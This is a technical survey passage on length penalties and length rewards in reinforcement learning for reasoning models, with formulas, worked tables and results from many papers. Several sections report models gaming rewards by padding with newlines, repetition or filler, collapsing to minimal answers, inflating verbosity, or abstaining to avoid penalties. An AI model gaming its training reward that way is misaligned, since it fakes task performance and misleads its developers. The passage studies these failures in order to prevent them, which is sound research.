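The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so when α is below 1, even an extremely long correct answer scores above a wrong one. A higher α gives shorter responses, so a developer can train several versions of a model with different trade-offs between length and accuracy.

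### One group under three rules

The table covers a group with three correct answers, of 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, and one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. It gives each answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The flat charge uses a maximum length of 8,000 tokens, Kimi's rule uses a weight of 1, and Arora and Zanette's rule uses α = 0.2.

| Rollout | Correctness only | Flat charge | Kimi's rule | Arora and Zanette's rule |
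|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.25 | +0.31 | +0.58 | +0.27 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.38 | +0.24 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +0.25 | +0.06 | −0.23 | +0.16 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.75 | −0.63 | −0.73 | −0.68 |

Under Kimi's rule, the update makes the longest correct answer less likely because its reward, though well above the wrong answer's, is below the group's mean. If the weight were below about 0.53, this answer would have a positive advantage. Doubling the flat penalty would make the longest correct answer's advantage negative too.

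With rewards of 1 and 0 for correctness, a correct answer's advantage is the share of wrong answers in the group minus the amount by which its penalty exceeds the group's average penalty. Training makes the answer less likely when this advantage is negative. In this group a quarter of the answers are wrong, so a correct answer's penalty can exceed the average by up to 0.25 before training makes it less likely. If every answer is correct, any answer with an above-average penalty becomes less likely under all three rules.

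*DRPO* identifies these negative advantages, which discourage valid reasoning, as the root cause of the accuracy loss from length rewards under GRPO. On an easy problem, the immediate damage is small because the policy can still produce shorter correct answers. But the update also makes the checks and second attempts in the long answer less likely, and the policy may need them for harder problems.

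Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse, because a small penalty then has as much effect as a large one when every answer is correct. Arora and Zanette left this division out because responses shortened quickly and accuracy dropped sharply when they trained with it. Batch-wide normalisation, which Liu, Dong and colleagues used under their short token limit, also avoids the problem, because a batch nearly always contains both right and wrong answers.

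### Giving up to avoid the charge

Under a flat per-token penalty, a policy that is unlikely to solve a problem may earn the most reward by stopping early. At the rate in the table, another 4,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.25 points, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. Kimi's rule creates a milder version of this incentive. When every rollout in a group is wrong, those in the longer half of the length range lose points and the others don't, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers.

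When a length penalty applies only to correct answers, a model gains no reward by giving up. Under Arora and Zanette's rule, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so even a 1% chance of success is worth pursuing. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues also penalize length only in correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that their experiments show this can make training more stable, but calls it an open question why such rewards resist collapse. Part of the reason is probably that they give the model no incentive to give up.

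A variant called LASER-DE gives a bonus to correct answers within the target length and also to wrong answers that exceed it, which encourages the policy to keep trying on problems it has not solved. The bonus for wrong answers has a loophole, because a response that is already going wrong earns more reward if it runs past the target. Filtering out cut-off responses creates a similar loophole.

Arora and Zanette prove that penalising length only in correct answers preserves accuracy in an idealised setting, where every prompt has at least one correct response and the model can assign any probability to any response. The best policy then answers every prompt correctly and briefly. This guarantee does not extend to real models, which have to choose between approaches that each fail some of the time.

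In the earlier example of a per-token penalty, the careful approach was right 90% of the time and the quick one 80%. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, the quick approach has the higher expected score once α passes a value between about 0.19 and 0.23, depending on how often the policy already uses each approach. In their experiments, α = 0.4 reduced accuracy noticeably more than smaller values did. They attribute this to responses shortening so quickly that the model probably could not adapt. Both this and the higher expected score for quick approaches may have contributed.

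### When a wrong answer sets the standard for length

Kimi's rule takes the shortest and longest rollouts from the whole group, including wrong ones. Suppose the wrong answer in the table had 14,000 tokens instead of 1,000. The correct answer of 6,000 tokens would then fall in the shorter half of the range, and its advantage would rise from −0.23 to +0.27 even though the answer itself was the same. This can happen regularly because wrong answers are often much longer than correct ones, and a single very long wrong answer can put every correct answer in the shorter half of the range.

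Arora and Zanette avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation of length from correct answers only. This fixes the length comparison, but the group's mean reward still mixes right and wrong answers, so long correct answers can still get negative advantages. *DRPO* also separates the baselines. It normalises the length signal for correct answers using only other correct answers, so a preference for short answers changes how strongly training reinforces a correct answer without penalising it.

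### Hard problems and the flat charge

A constant penalty per token lowers rewards more on hard problems because they need longer answers. GRPO removes part of this effect by subtracting the group's mean reward. If every answer to a problem needs at least 8,000 tokens, the penalty for those tokens is the same for every rollout and cancels. Differences in length within the group still affect rewards. When answers to an easy problem range from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and answers to a hard one range from 8,000 to 16,000, the penalty creates reward differences eight times as large on the hard problem.

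Arora and Zanette scale the length penalty separately for each prompt, which makes it comparable across easy and hard problems. In their experiments, training with a penalty weight of α = 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems, but by only 22% on the AIME, compared with the same training without the penalty (α = 0).

Other developers also turn the penalty off for problems that the policy still often fails. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applies a length reward only to problems on which average accuracy reaches a threshold. The reward compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers. This shortened DeepScaleR's responses considerably and kept accuracy close to its original level, while a lower token limit shortened them only slightly. Hou and colleagues had shortened the same model's responses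 by 43% with a token limit alone, so the limit's small effect here probably depends on how tight it was.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, uses the same kind of gate but reweights the advantages of correct answers instead of adding a length term to the reward. The reweighting applies only when the policy's success rate on the question is high. Runs with this adjustment had similar reward curves to runs without it, but produced substantially shorter responses.

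A correct answer's advantage is also closest to turning negative when the success rate is high. So a gate of this kind protects rare successes on hard problems, but does not by itself address the objection in *DRPO*. A method that adjusts only the size of positive advantages, as *Intern-S2-Preview* does, can address both concerns.

### Subtracting a penalty or multiplying by one

When a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, multiplying the reward by a length factor is the same as subtracting a penalty from correct answers only. Arora and Zanette's rule can be described either way. The choice between the two methods matters when answers can receive partial credit.

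Suppose a poor but useful answer has a quality score of 0.2 and an empty response scores 0. Subtracting a length penalty of 0.3 lowers the answer's score to −0.1, below the empty response, whereas multiplying the score by 0.7, a 30% penalty, leaves it at 0.14, still above the empty response. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes this kind of rescaling, called Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), in place of a fixed deduction. GR³ is meant to encourage brevity without weakening the model's ability to solve tasks.

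The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes both forms in a model that transcribes documents. A length factor multiplies seven content scores, and reduces or removes their credit when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference text, or repeats itself. A separate deduction applies only to overlong outputs, because a deduction for shortness could give an empty page a higher reward than half a page of correct text. The calculation adds 250 characters to the lengths it compares, so that the model does not lose most of its credit for missing a few words on a nearly empty page.

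A length penalty that multiplies the reward works only if rewards are never negative. If a wrong answer scores −1, a penalty factor of 0.7 raises its score to −0.7, so the policy can increase its reward by making wrong answers longer.

### Penalties that start late or adjust themselves

A penalty that applies from the first step can shorten responses before the policy has learned to reason well. Du and colleagues therefore train without the penalty at first, then apply it at constant strength. Yuan and colleagues also delay their penalty, which they call "lazy". They shorten responses during training partly to reduce the compute that training uses, which compressing responses after training cannot do.

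According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Light-R1's training caps the bonus for short correct answers to prevent an early collapse in response length, and Su and Cardie adjust the strength of the length penalty according to the current accuracy of the model being trained.

How quickly responses shorten seems to matter in its own right. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that shortening responses too quickly always hurt accuracy. Its method, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty to only some of the groups in each batch. When that share was too large, accuracy was hard to maintain.

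*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model to judge computer programs and switches its length penalty on and off in phases. During an active phase, a rollout is penalized only if it scores at least 0.9, it is long for its group, and at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. Of two runs from the same starting point, one with this scheme and one without, the run with it had shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and it avoided a late fall in reward that occurred in the other.

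In a third run, the penalty stayed on continuously. Median length fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The drop in turns suggests that the policy investigated less, in addition to writing more briefly.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Leash*, replace the schedule with a feedback rule. They treat length control as constrained optimisation: maximise correctness, provided that average length stays at or below a target. With r = +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the reward is

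reward = r − w × max(0, L/L_target − 1), kept between −1 and +1

Here w is the strength of the penalty. After each step, the trainer adjusts it:

new w = w + step size × (average L/L_target − 1)

With a target of 4,000 tokens, an average length of 12,000 and a step size of 0.005, w rises by 0.01. If the average falls to 3,000 tokens, w decreases by 0.00125. The trainer keeps w between 0 and 1. Responses below the target receive no penalty or bonus, because a bonus would reward the policy for continuing to shorten them. Since a wrong answer already has the lowest permitted reward, only correct answers can lose reward for length.

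Li, Ma and colleagues also trained models with a constant w. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the adjustable penalty gave an average accuracy of 33.9% with 5,873 tokens, and the constant one gave 31.5% with 6,635. On a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a target of 8,000 tokens, the two gave nearly identical results, at 70.1% and 69.9%. *Leash* divides advantages by each group's standard deviation, so when every answer in a group is right, the value of w has little effect on how strongly the penalty influences training. This may be one reason adjusting w made so little difference on the Qwen3 model.

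### How much length the methods saved, and at what cost

| Method | Test | Change in length | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, 7B model, α = 0.1 | MATH-500 | −30% | −1 |
| Arora and Zanette, 7B model, α = 0.2 | AIME 2024 | about −36% | −2 |
| LASER-D, a LASER variant that adapts its target to difficulty | AIME 2024 | −64% | +5.3 |
| GRPO-λ | Five benchmarks | −47.3% | +1.48 |
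| *Leash*, 1.5B model, target 4,000 | Four mathematics competitions | −62.7% | +0.8 |
| *Leash*, 4B model, target 12,000 | Four mathematics competitions | −26.2% | −1.0 |
| *Leash*, 4B model, target 8,000 | Four mathematics competitions | −38.4% | −5.5 |
| *Beyond the Verdict*, penalty always on | Judging programs | −25% | −3.2 |

The LASER-D figures come from the 2026 conference version of its paper, which covers five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models and tests differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

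In *Leash*, the small distilled model used nearly two thirds fewer tokens and became slightly more accurate, while the stronger model used 38% fewer tokens and lost 5.5 points of accuracy. The abstract's statement that reasoning length fell by 60% with competitive performance therefore describes only the small model. On science and general-knowledge questions outside the training domain, the stronger model with the tighter length target used 30% fewer tokens and lost 0.6 points, so the accuracy loss was mostly in competition mathematics.

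As with token limits, when a distilled model first undergoes reinforcement learning, its accuracy gains can hide a loss caused by the length penalty. This training can also shorten responses without any penalty. Arora and Zanette found shorter responses even at α = 0, where the penalty is off, and attribute this either to the lack of earlier reinforcement learning or to problems that were too easy. The right baseline is therefore a run without a length term.

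The token limit can cause the same confusion. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that models trained within a short context may learn to give short answers regardless of the length reward, so it is unclear how much of the compression in earlier work came from the reward. Arora and Zanette, and Li, Ma and colleagues, trained with limits of about 32,000 tokens, which makes this explanation less likely for their results.

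Li, Ma and colleagues also retested other released models. LASER-DE scored 34.6% with 7,366 tokens, while their own method, *Leash*, scored 33.9% with 5,873. These results show a trade-off between accuracy and length, so a developer who values accuracy more would choose LASER-DE, although they describe *Leash* as clearly better.

### The best length for one answer and for many

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length* (2026) found that a single response was most likely to be correct at an intermediate length. But the accuracy of the most common answer among many sampled responses to the same problem kept rising as responses got longer.

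Longer reasoning can make a single response slightly less likely to be right while making the most common answer across many responses more likely to be right, because the most common answer also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. For example, with short reasoning, a model might give the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, so its most common answer is wrong. With long reasoning, it might give the right answer 37% of the time and no wrong answer more than 15% of the time, so its most common answer is right.

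The decline past the peak may therefore occur because individual responses differ more often from the model's most common answer, even as that answer becomes more reliably correct. Short responses can instead agree on a wrong answer, and taking more samples does not correct this.

The finding suggests that a length chosen for the accuracy of single responses, which suits a product that gives each user one response, may be too short for a system that takes a vote over several. Voting multiplies the number of tokens used, however, so under a fixed budget a developer would have to compare a few long responses with many short ones. The finding also suggests that training a model to make its long responses more consistent might recover accuracy without shortening them.

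### A current recipe: MiMo-V2.6

*MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, October 2026) combines several of these remedies at large scale. Xiaomi trained two models, with 310 billion and about one trillion parameters, mostly on agentic programming tasks. The trainer sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, and the average rollout was well over 100,000 tokens long.

Only successful rollouts pay, and only in groups whose success rate exceeds a threshold. The trainer takes a chosen percentile of the successful rollouts' lengths as the reference length L*. The deduction is

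X × [(L/L* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ)]^γ

with the part in square brackets kept between 0 and 1. X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess length that costs nothing, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and γ controls how gently it begins.

Suppose L* is 100,000 tokens, X = 0.5, δ = 0.2, s = 1 and γ = 2. Rollouts of up to 120,000 tokens have no deduction. A rollout of 160,000 tokens has an excess of 0.6, so the bracketed term is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 and the deduction is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. At 200,000 tokens and above, the deduction is 0.5.

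The recipe filters out groups in which every rollout passes, and it computes advantages by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It therefore avoids the problem Arora and Zanette found, in which a small penalty dominates the advantages in an easy group. A passing rollout can still get a negative advantage, however. If 15 of 16 rollouts pass and only one of those 15 receives the deduction of 0.125, its advantage is about −0.05 before any other adjustment.

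Xiaomi reports that the penalty improved generalisation and curbed rapid growth in tokens. Responses still lengthened during training, and benchmark scores rose. Slowing the growth without reversing it seems a sensible aim for agents that are still learning harder tasks.

Another part of the recipe restrained length without measuring it. For most programming tasks, a grading agent compared the solutions that passed the tests and shifted positive advantage towards the better ones, favouring precise changes with no unnecessary additions. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, token counts and turns grew rapidly without this grader, and more rollouts hit the limit. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly stable, tokens grew gradually, and the success rate kept improving. Some of the extra length apparently came from poor work that the grader could recognise, such as speculative workarounds.

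Grading accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's training cost. A length penalty takes almost no compute, but it does not distinguish a workaround from a useful test.

### When no rule marks an answer correct

Most of these safeguards depend on knowing which answers are correct. For essays, instructions and general advice, the reward is a grade from a reward model or another language model. There is no obvious grade at which an answer becomes good enough to justify its length, and two acceptable answers may still differ greatly in quality.

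A length penalty can depend on the length of a reference answer. *Read Before You Use* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images, with a language model grading each answer from 0 to 1. Answers up to twice the reference's length receive no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly to 0.5 at four times the reference's length. If the reference has 10 words, a 30-word answer loses 0.25 and a 40-word answer 0.5, so a fully correct 40-word answer gets the same reward as a half-correct 20-word answer.

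*How2Everything* (2026) trains models to write step-by-step instructions, with an extra reward for staying close to the reference's length, which averages 97 tokens. It shows how much a reference-based term like this can change the measured quality.

| Model | With length reward: score | With length reward: tokens | Without it: score | Without it: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.5 | 98 | 54.4 | 130 |
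| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 97 | 67.0 | 149 |

*How2Everything* calls the longer outputs verbosity hacking and considers length control necessary. That may be right, since a grader can reward detail that no reader needs. But instructions of 149 tokens are still short, and some of the added steps may have been useful. The scores alone can't be used to separate padding from improvement; that would take a judgement of quality that isn't affected by length.

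*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used such an adjustment. Training with a reward model lengthened responses on open-ended prompts but not on mathematics problems, where every trained model stayed within 433 to 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466. On AlpacaEval, a general instruction benchmark, the base model averaged 668 tokens. Training with a reward model on mathematics prompts reduced this to 400, while training with it on chat prompts raised it to 729. Whether responses grow therefore depends on the training prompts as well as on the reward model's bias toward long answers.

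On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the models trained on open-ended prompts wrote longer answers. Controlling statistically for length and formatting lowered their win rates by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change the models' ranking, so most of their advantage came from something else.

For tasks where answers can't be marked right or wrong, *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the group's average quality as the dividing line. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6, so training on quality alone would reinforce the first two. If the second answer is long and a length penalty takes 0.3 from its score, its reward falls to 0.5 and the mean falls to 0.525. Training then discourages that answer, although its quality is the second-best in the group.

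To prevent this, the method uses quality to determine whether training reinforces an answer, and length only to adjust how strongly. The brevity bonus also depends on the quality differences among the favoured answers, so that a short answer does not overtake a clearly better long one. The paper contrasts this with Group Relative Length Control, which NVIDIA introduced with its Nemotron 3 Nano model. That method adds length adjustments and gives a brevity bonus only to answers of sufficient quality, but does so before the trainer computes advantages, so these changes can still flip an advantage's sign.

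This solution depends on the grader. If the grader gives long answers higher scores, they are more likely to be above the group's average, and the method then protects them. In some tasks, length is also part of what the user wants. The flat penalty in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* improved both accuracy and efficiency when a model had to decide whether a story contained a flaw, but according to the paper, such a penalty would probably be harder to balance for long-form writing.

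## Rewards for longer reasoning, for a set length, and against hasty answers

Some developers have the opposite problem of a model that answers too soon. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, so several research groups rewarded length directly, hoping that this would also improve reasoning.

### Paying for length

A reward for correct answers can favour short responses when the correct answers tend to be shorter. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found this pattern in its own model. Training only on the longer responses would have wasted the rest of the data, so the study instead changed the reward so that correct responses scored higher than wrong ones and, within each group, longer responses scored higher than shorter ones.

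Responses grew longer, but performance fell in every variant except one that rewarded reasoning actions. The paper calls this length hacking. One likely cause is that even a tiny length bonus has a large effect when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, so on problems the policy can't solve, it learns only to write more.

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a similar failure in a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Reinforcement learning on the instruction-tuned version raised accuracy, but responses became much shorter early in training and stayed trivial. With a length reward, responses grew much longer on average, but benchmark accuracy stayed about the same.

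In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, some models earned the length reward by writing strings of newline characters or repeating themselves. This happened mostly in small models that did not already write out their reasoning reliably. It usually began early in training and could cause a sudden, permanent collapse of the policy. To prevent this, the paper uses a stepped reward that gives 0.5 for at least 100 tokens, 1.0 above a higher threshold, and nothing for a response with more than five newlines in a row. The steps let the policy reach the target length gradually, but the newline check does not catch other filler, such as repeated text.

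Length rewards sometimes help. When *Video-R1* (2025) removed the length reward from its training on questions about videos, responses got shorter and average performance fell. With the reward, length rose and then levelled off. The paper speculates that the reward preserved a style of deep reasoning that the model would otherwise have lost. That would fit the failure in the two-billion-parameter model, which had little reasoning to preserve. The length term that Xin and colleagues added to their layout reward also helped. It decreases once a response passes half the maximum length, so the policy gains nothing by writing up to the limit.

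### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, designed a reward that favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Any correct answer scores above any wrong one. The idea is that a policy that has solved a problem should stop, while one that is failing should keep trying. For a response of L tokens and a maximum of L_max, the reward follows a cosine curve:

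reward = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end) (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

r_start is the reward at length zero, and r_end is the reward at the maximum length. Correct and wrong answers have separate pairs of values. For example, as length grows from zero to a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the reward for a correct answer might fall from 2 to 1 and the reward for a wrong one rise from −2 to −1.

| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
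|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.85 | −1.85 |
| 4,000 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| 6,000 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Suppose the extra text doesn't help, so the chance of success is the same at 2,000 tokens as at 6,000. The longer response then earns 0.71 points less than the shorter one if the answer is right and 0.71 more if it is wrong. On average, padding lowers the reward by 0.57 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time and raises it by 0.57 for one that is right 10% of the time. With these values, padding raises the average reward whenever the policy fails more than half the time.

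Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The pressure to do this was greatest when training accuracy was low. As responses grew longer, the word "alternatively", which they counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became rarer. That count is a crude measure, but the repetition is also visible in the text.

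The remedy was a penalty on repeated sequences of tokens. It worked best when the trainer applied it to the repeated tokens themselves, because a single score for the whole response would not have identified which of several thousand tokens were bad. Discounting also helped, since it limits how much of the penalty reaches text written long before the repetition.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) used the cosine reward for medical reasoning. Responses gradually lengthened, which the paper interprets as a sign of more thorough reasoning. The added length alone doesn't establish this, because the reward is higher for longer wrong answers regardless of their content.

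### When the reasoning disappears

Some policies stop writing out their reasoning when they aren't rewarded for it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training in which the reward depended only on whether the final label was right. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content before the "True" or "False". Accuracy soon stopped improving.

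Response length can also collapse suddenly, late in training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to pick the better of two research ideas, with rewards for the final answer and the layout. At around 23,000 steps, responses became much longer and the reward dropped. Responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the layout and the label, and stayed at that length while the reward recovered to roughly its previous level.

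The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. The model did about as well without the earlier reasoning, which is evidence that the reasoning had not been raising its reward. This matches Hanna and Corrado's condition, under which rewarding outcomes sustains thinking only where thinking improves them. In Yu and colleagues' work on questions about sound, plain GRPO also drove response length close to zero by the end of training, while removing the length penalty from their full reward made length increase sharply.

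A short answer is hasty only if more reasoning would have improved it or if somebody needed to read the reasoning. For example, a moderator who has to justify a decision needs an explanation even if the label is right.

The bluntest device against hasty answers is a minimum length. *Thinker* (2025) trains a model to answer quickly, then to reason slowly, and then to summarise the slow reasoning. The summary's reward is

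reward = 1 if the summary's answer matches the slow one + c × log P(summary | original question)

The second term favours summaries that the model could plausibly have written in its quick mode. The model still sometimes produced very short answers, so the trainer sets the reward to 0 for any summary below a minimum length, such as 300 tokens.

The second term may have contributed to the problem, because a log probability is never positive and each additional token lowers it unless the trainer averages it over the tokens. The threshold also slightly favors a summary that is too short over a long one with the wrong answer if c is positive, since the long one then scores below 0. The policy could also meet the 300-token minimum with filler.

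*SAIL-RL* (2025) scores the decision to reason rather than the number of tokens. Its model, which works with images and text, first judges whether a question needs reasoning. A judge scores that decision, so the model loses reward if it skips reasoning on a question that needs it. A separate "thinking reward" scores the reasoning itself. Adding this to a reward for answers raised scores by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning with images. The model rewarded only for answers had a "reasoning collapse" late in training, when its reasoning and final answer stopped agreeing. The gains support scoring the quality of reasoning, but they don't isolate the effect of scoring the decision to reason.

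A policy can also lengthen its final answers without reasoning more. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) extends training without worked examples to general questions, where a grader may prefer long answers. Without a length penalty, the final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With a penalty that ties answer length to reasoning length, both grew together and the answers were shorter on average. This penalty encourages the policy to reason more before giving a long answer, but the policy could easily get around it by padding the reasoning.

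### Penalising wrong answers until the model stops answering

Another way to discourage hasty guesses is to subtract points for wrong answers and let the model say that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt earns on average

G = p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3, when it is more than 75% likely.

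The policy can stop answering altogether. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) tracked 432 to 461 prompts in each of three training runs. In all three, the median probability that the policy would attempt an answer fell below 1% by step 10 and below 0.002% by the end. In matched control runs, it stayed at 100%.

The paper's title names two causes: the reward stops training the model, and so does the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which should pull it back. A simplified calculation shows how both can fail at once. Let q be the probability of attempting an answer. A small change in the policy's preference for attempting changes the average reward in proportion to q(1 − q) × G, and the drift penalty in proportion to q(1 − q) times the log-odds distance from the reference model. As q approaches zero, q(1 − q) shrinks faster than the distance grows,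 so both effects approach zero.

The table assumes a reference model that attempts half of all questions, and groups of eight rollouts.

| Chance of an attempt | Pull of the reward, if G = 1 | Pull of the drift penalty | Groups with at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 18% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.026 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.08% |

When all eight rollouts abstain, they all score 0, so the group carries no signal and the model can't learn that answering would earn more reward, even if it would now answer correctly every time. Early penalties on questions the model can't answer probably start the shift toward abstaining, because the same network controls whether it attempts the questions it can answer.

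In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model eventually resumed answering questions after training had led it to abstain. Before training, the model answered 91% of the questions it could answer, but only 51% when the prompt allowed it to abstain. The median probability of an attempt collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, and then returned to 100%. The mean reached only 65%, so the model was still mostly abstaining on some questions.

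Grading errors make the problem worse. A manual audit of 3,600 answers found that the automatic checker erred in only one direction, rejecting correct answers that used another name, a full sentence or a different language. If a model is right 55% of the time, λ = 1, and the checker rejects a tenth of the correct answers, the model's measured accuracy is 49.5%. Attempts then lose reward on average, so the policy learns to abstain on questions it usually gets right.

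### A token target in the prompt

Every method so far builds one idea of the proper length into the model. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose. Each training prompt ends with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, and the reward falls with the distance from that target:

reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − length|

Correctness is 1 or 0. With a target of 2,000 tokens, one group of four might look like this:

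| Rollout | Reward | Difference from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,800 tokens | 0.94 | +0.40 |
| Correct, 2,600 tokens | 0.82 | +0.28 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | −0.54 |

The target length can change which approach to a problem scores best. In the earlier example, the careful approach is right 90% of the time and uses 4,000 tokens, while the quick one is right 80% of the time and uses 1,000. If the user asks for 1,000 tokens, the quick approach scores 0.8 on average and the careful one 0. If the user asks for 4,000, the careful approach scores 0.9 and the quick one −0.1. A fixed penalty per token would favour the same approach in both cases.

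Aggarwal and Welleck found that users could trade accuracy smoothly against computation on a wide range of tasks, and that L1 did better than S1, an earlier method of controlling length. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o when both used the same amount of reasoning. Training with length targets had apparently made the model good at short reasoning, which the researchers had not expected.

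An exact target also rewards padding. If a problem takes 800 tokens and the user asked for 3,000, a correct answer that stops at 800 scores 0.34, and one padded to 3,000 scores 1. The method's second form treats the target as a maximum. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training for about 300 steps on exact targets to teach length control, then about 100 on maximum targets to shorten the reasoning where possible.

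The weight of 0.0003 also needs to suit the range of target lengths. Aggarwal and Welleck used targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. A correct answer scores below a wrong answer of the right length only if it misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens, so correct answers usually score higher. *CODA* (2026) gives the same weight with targets of up to 10,000 tokens. If a prompt asks for 10,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens then scores −1.4, while a wrong answer of exactly 10,000 scores 0.

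*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* points out that sampling targets from a wide range can also make training unstable, because in a window of about 16,000 tokens the targets are spread so thinly that rewards fluctuate. Other developers use a few fixed targets. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) drew from a small set, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn, and HyperCLOVA X THINK used five targets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

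### Beam's effort setting

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a broader version of this control. The model receives an effort value that controls the budget for the rollout, and the reward includes a linear length penalty. Varying the effort value during training teaches the model to adapt its token use to the budget.

The budget varies during training and the model is told which one applies, unlike with an ordinary token limit. *Budget Internalization* found that training under one fixed limit could leave a model unable to use a larger one. Training under many announced budgets should make a model less likely to treat any one of them as permanent.

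Beam's results on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, are consistent with that. At an effort of 512, the model solved 35% of tasks on the first attempt when training was 79% complete, and 41% at the end. The final version's score was still rising as effort increased to 512. It solved more tasks than the model before reinforcement learning did with responses of similar length, and needed fewer tokens for a similar score. Reinforcement learning also widened the range of effort settings over which more computation helped.

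These comparisons show that the training as a whole worked. Ordinary practice on programming tasks would also raise the score, so measuring how much of the improvement came from varying the budget would require a run without the effort setting.

### Rewarding or penalising length question by question

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026), from September, lets the results on each question decide whether length is good or bad. The method compares the average accuracy of short and long responses to a question q and sets a direction d(q): +1 if the long ones do better, −1 if the short ones do, and 0 if they tie. The reward is

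reward = correctness + d(q) × (length / maximum length)

With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, if long responses do better on a question, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 1.25 and one of 6,000 tokens scores 1.75. If short responses do better, the same answers score 0.75 and 0.25. If every response is right, or every one is wrong, long and short responses do equally well and length has no effect. The method therefore acts mainly on questions that the model solves some of the time.

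No wrong answer can score above a correct one, so the length term is secondary to correctness in ranking answers, as the paper says. But the length term can be as large as the correctness term. Where the direction is +1, another 4,000 tokens add 0.5 points, as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. Filler tokens count as much as reasoning tokens, so the failures of simple length rewards could recur on the questions where reasoning matters.

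The method also rewards or penalizes length at full strength however small the accuracy gap, so chance can decide the direction. Suppose short and long responses to a question are each right half the time, and the trainer samples eight of each. The two groups will have the same number of correct responses only 20% of the time. In the other 80%, the method will reward or penalize length even though it makes no difference to accuracy on that question. Scaling the term by the accuracy gap would reduce this noise.

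### Can a model learn how much thinking a problem needs?

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models used more tokens on harder questions, but that correct responses to a given question were typically shorter than incorrect ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted responses by their length relative to others on the same problem. In DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then fell.

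Neither pattern shows what would happen if the model wrote more or less. A response that has gone wrong tends to run long, so the longest responses can be the least accurate even if stopping early would not have made them correct. Comparing short and long responses to decide which to reward has the same weakness. The short ones may do better because easy attempts end quickly.

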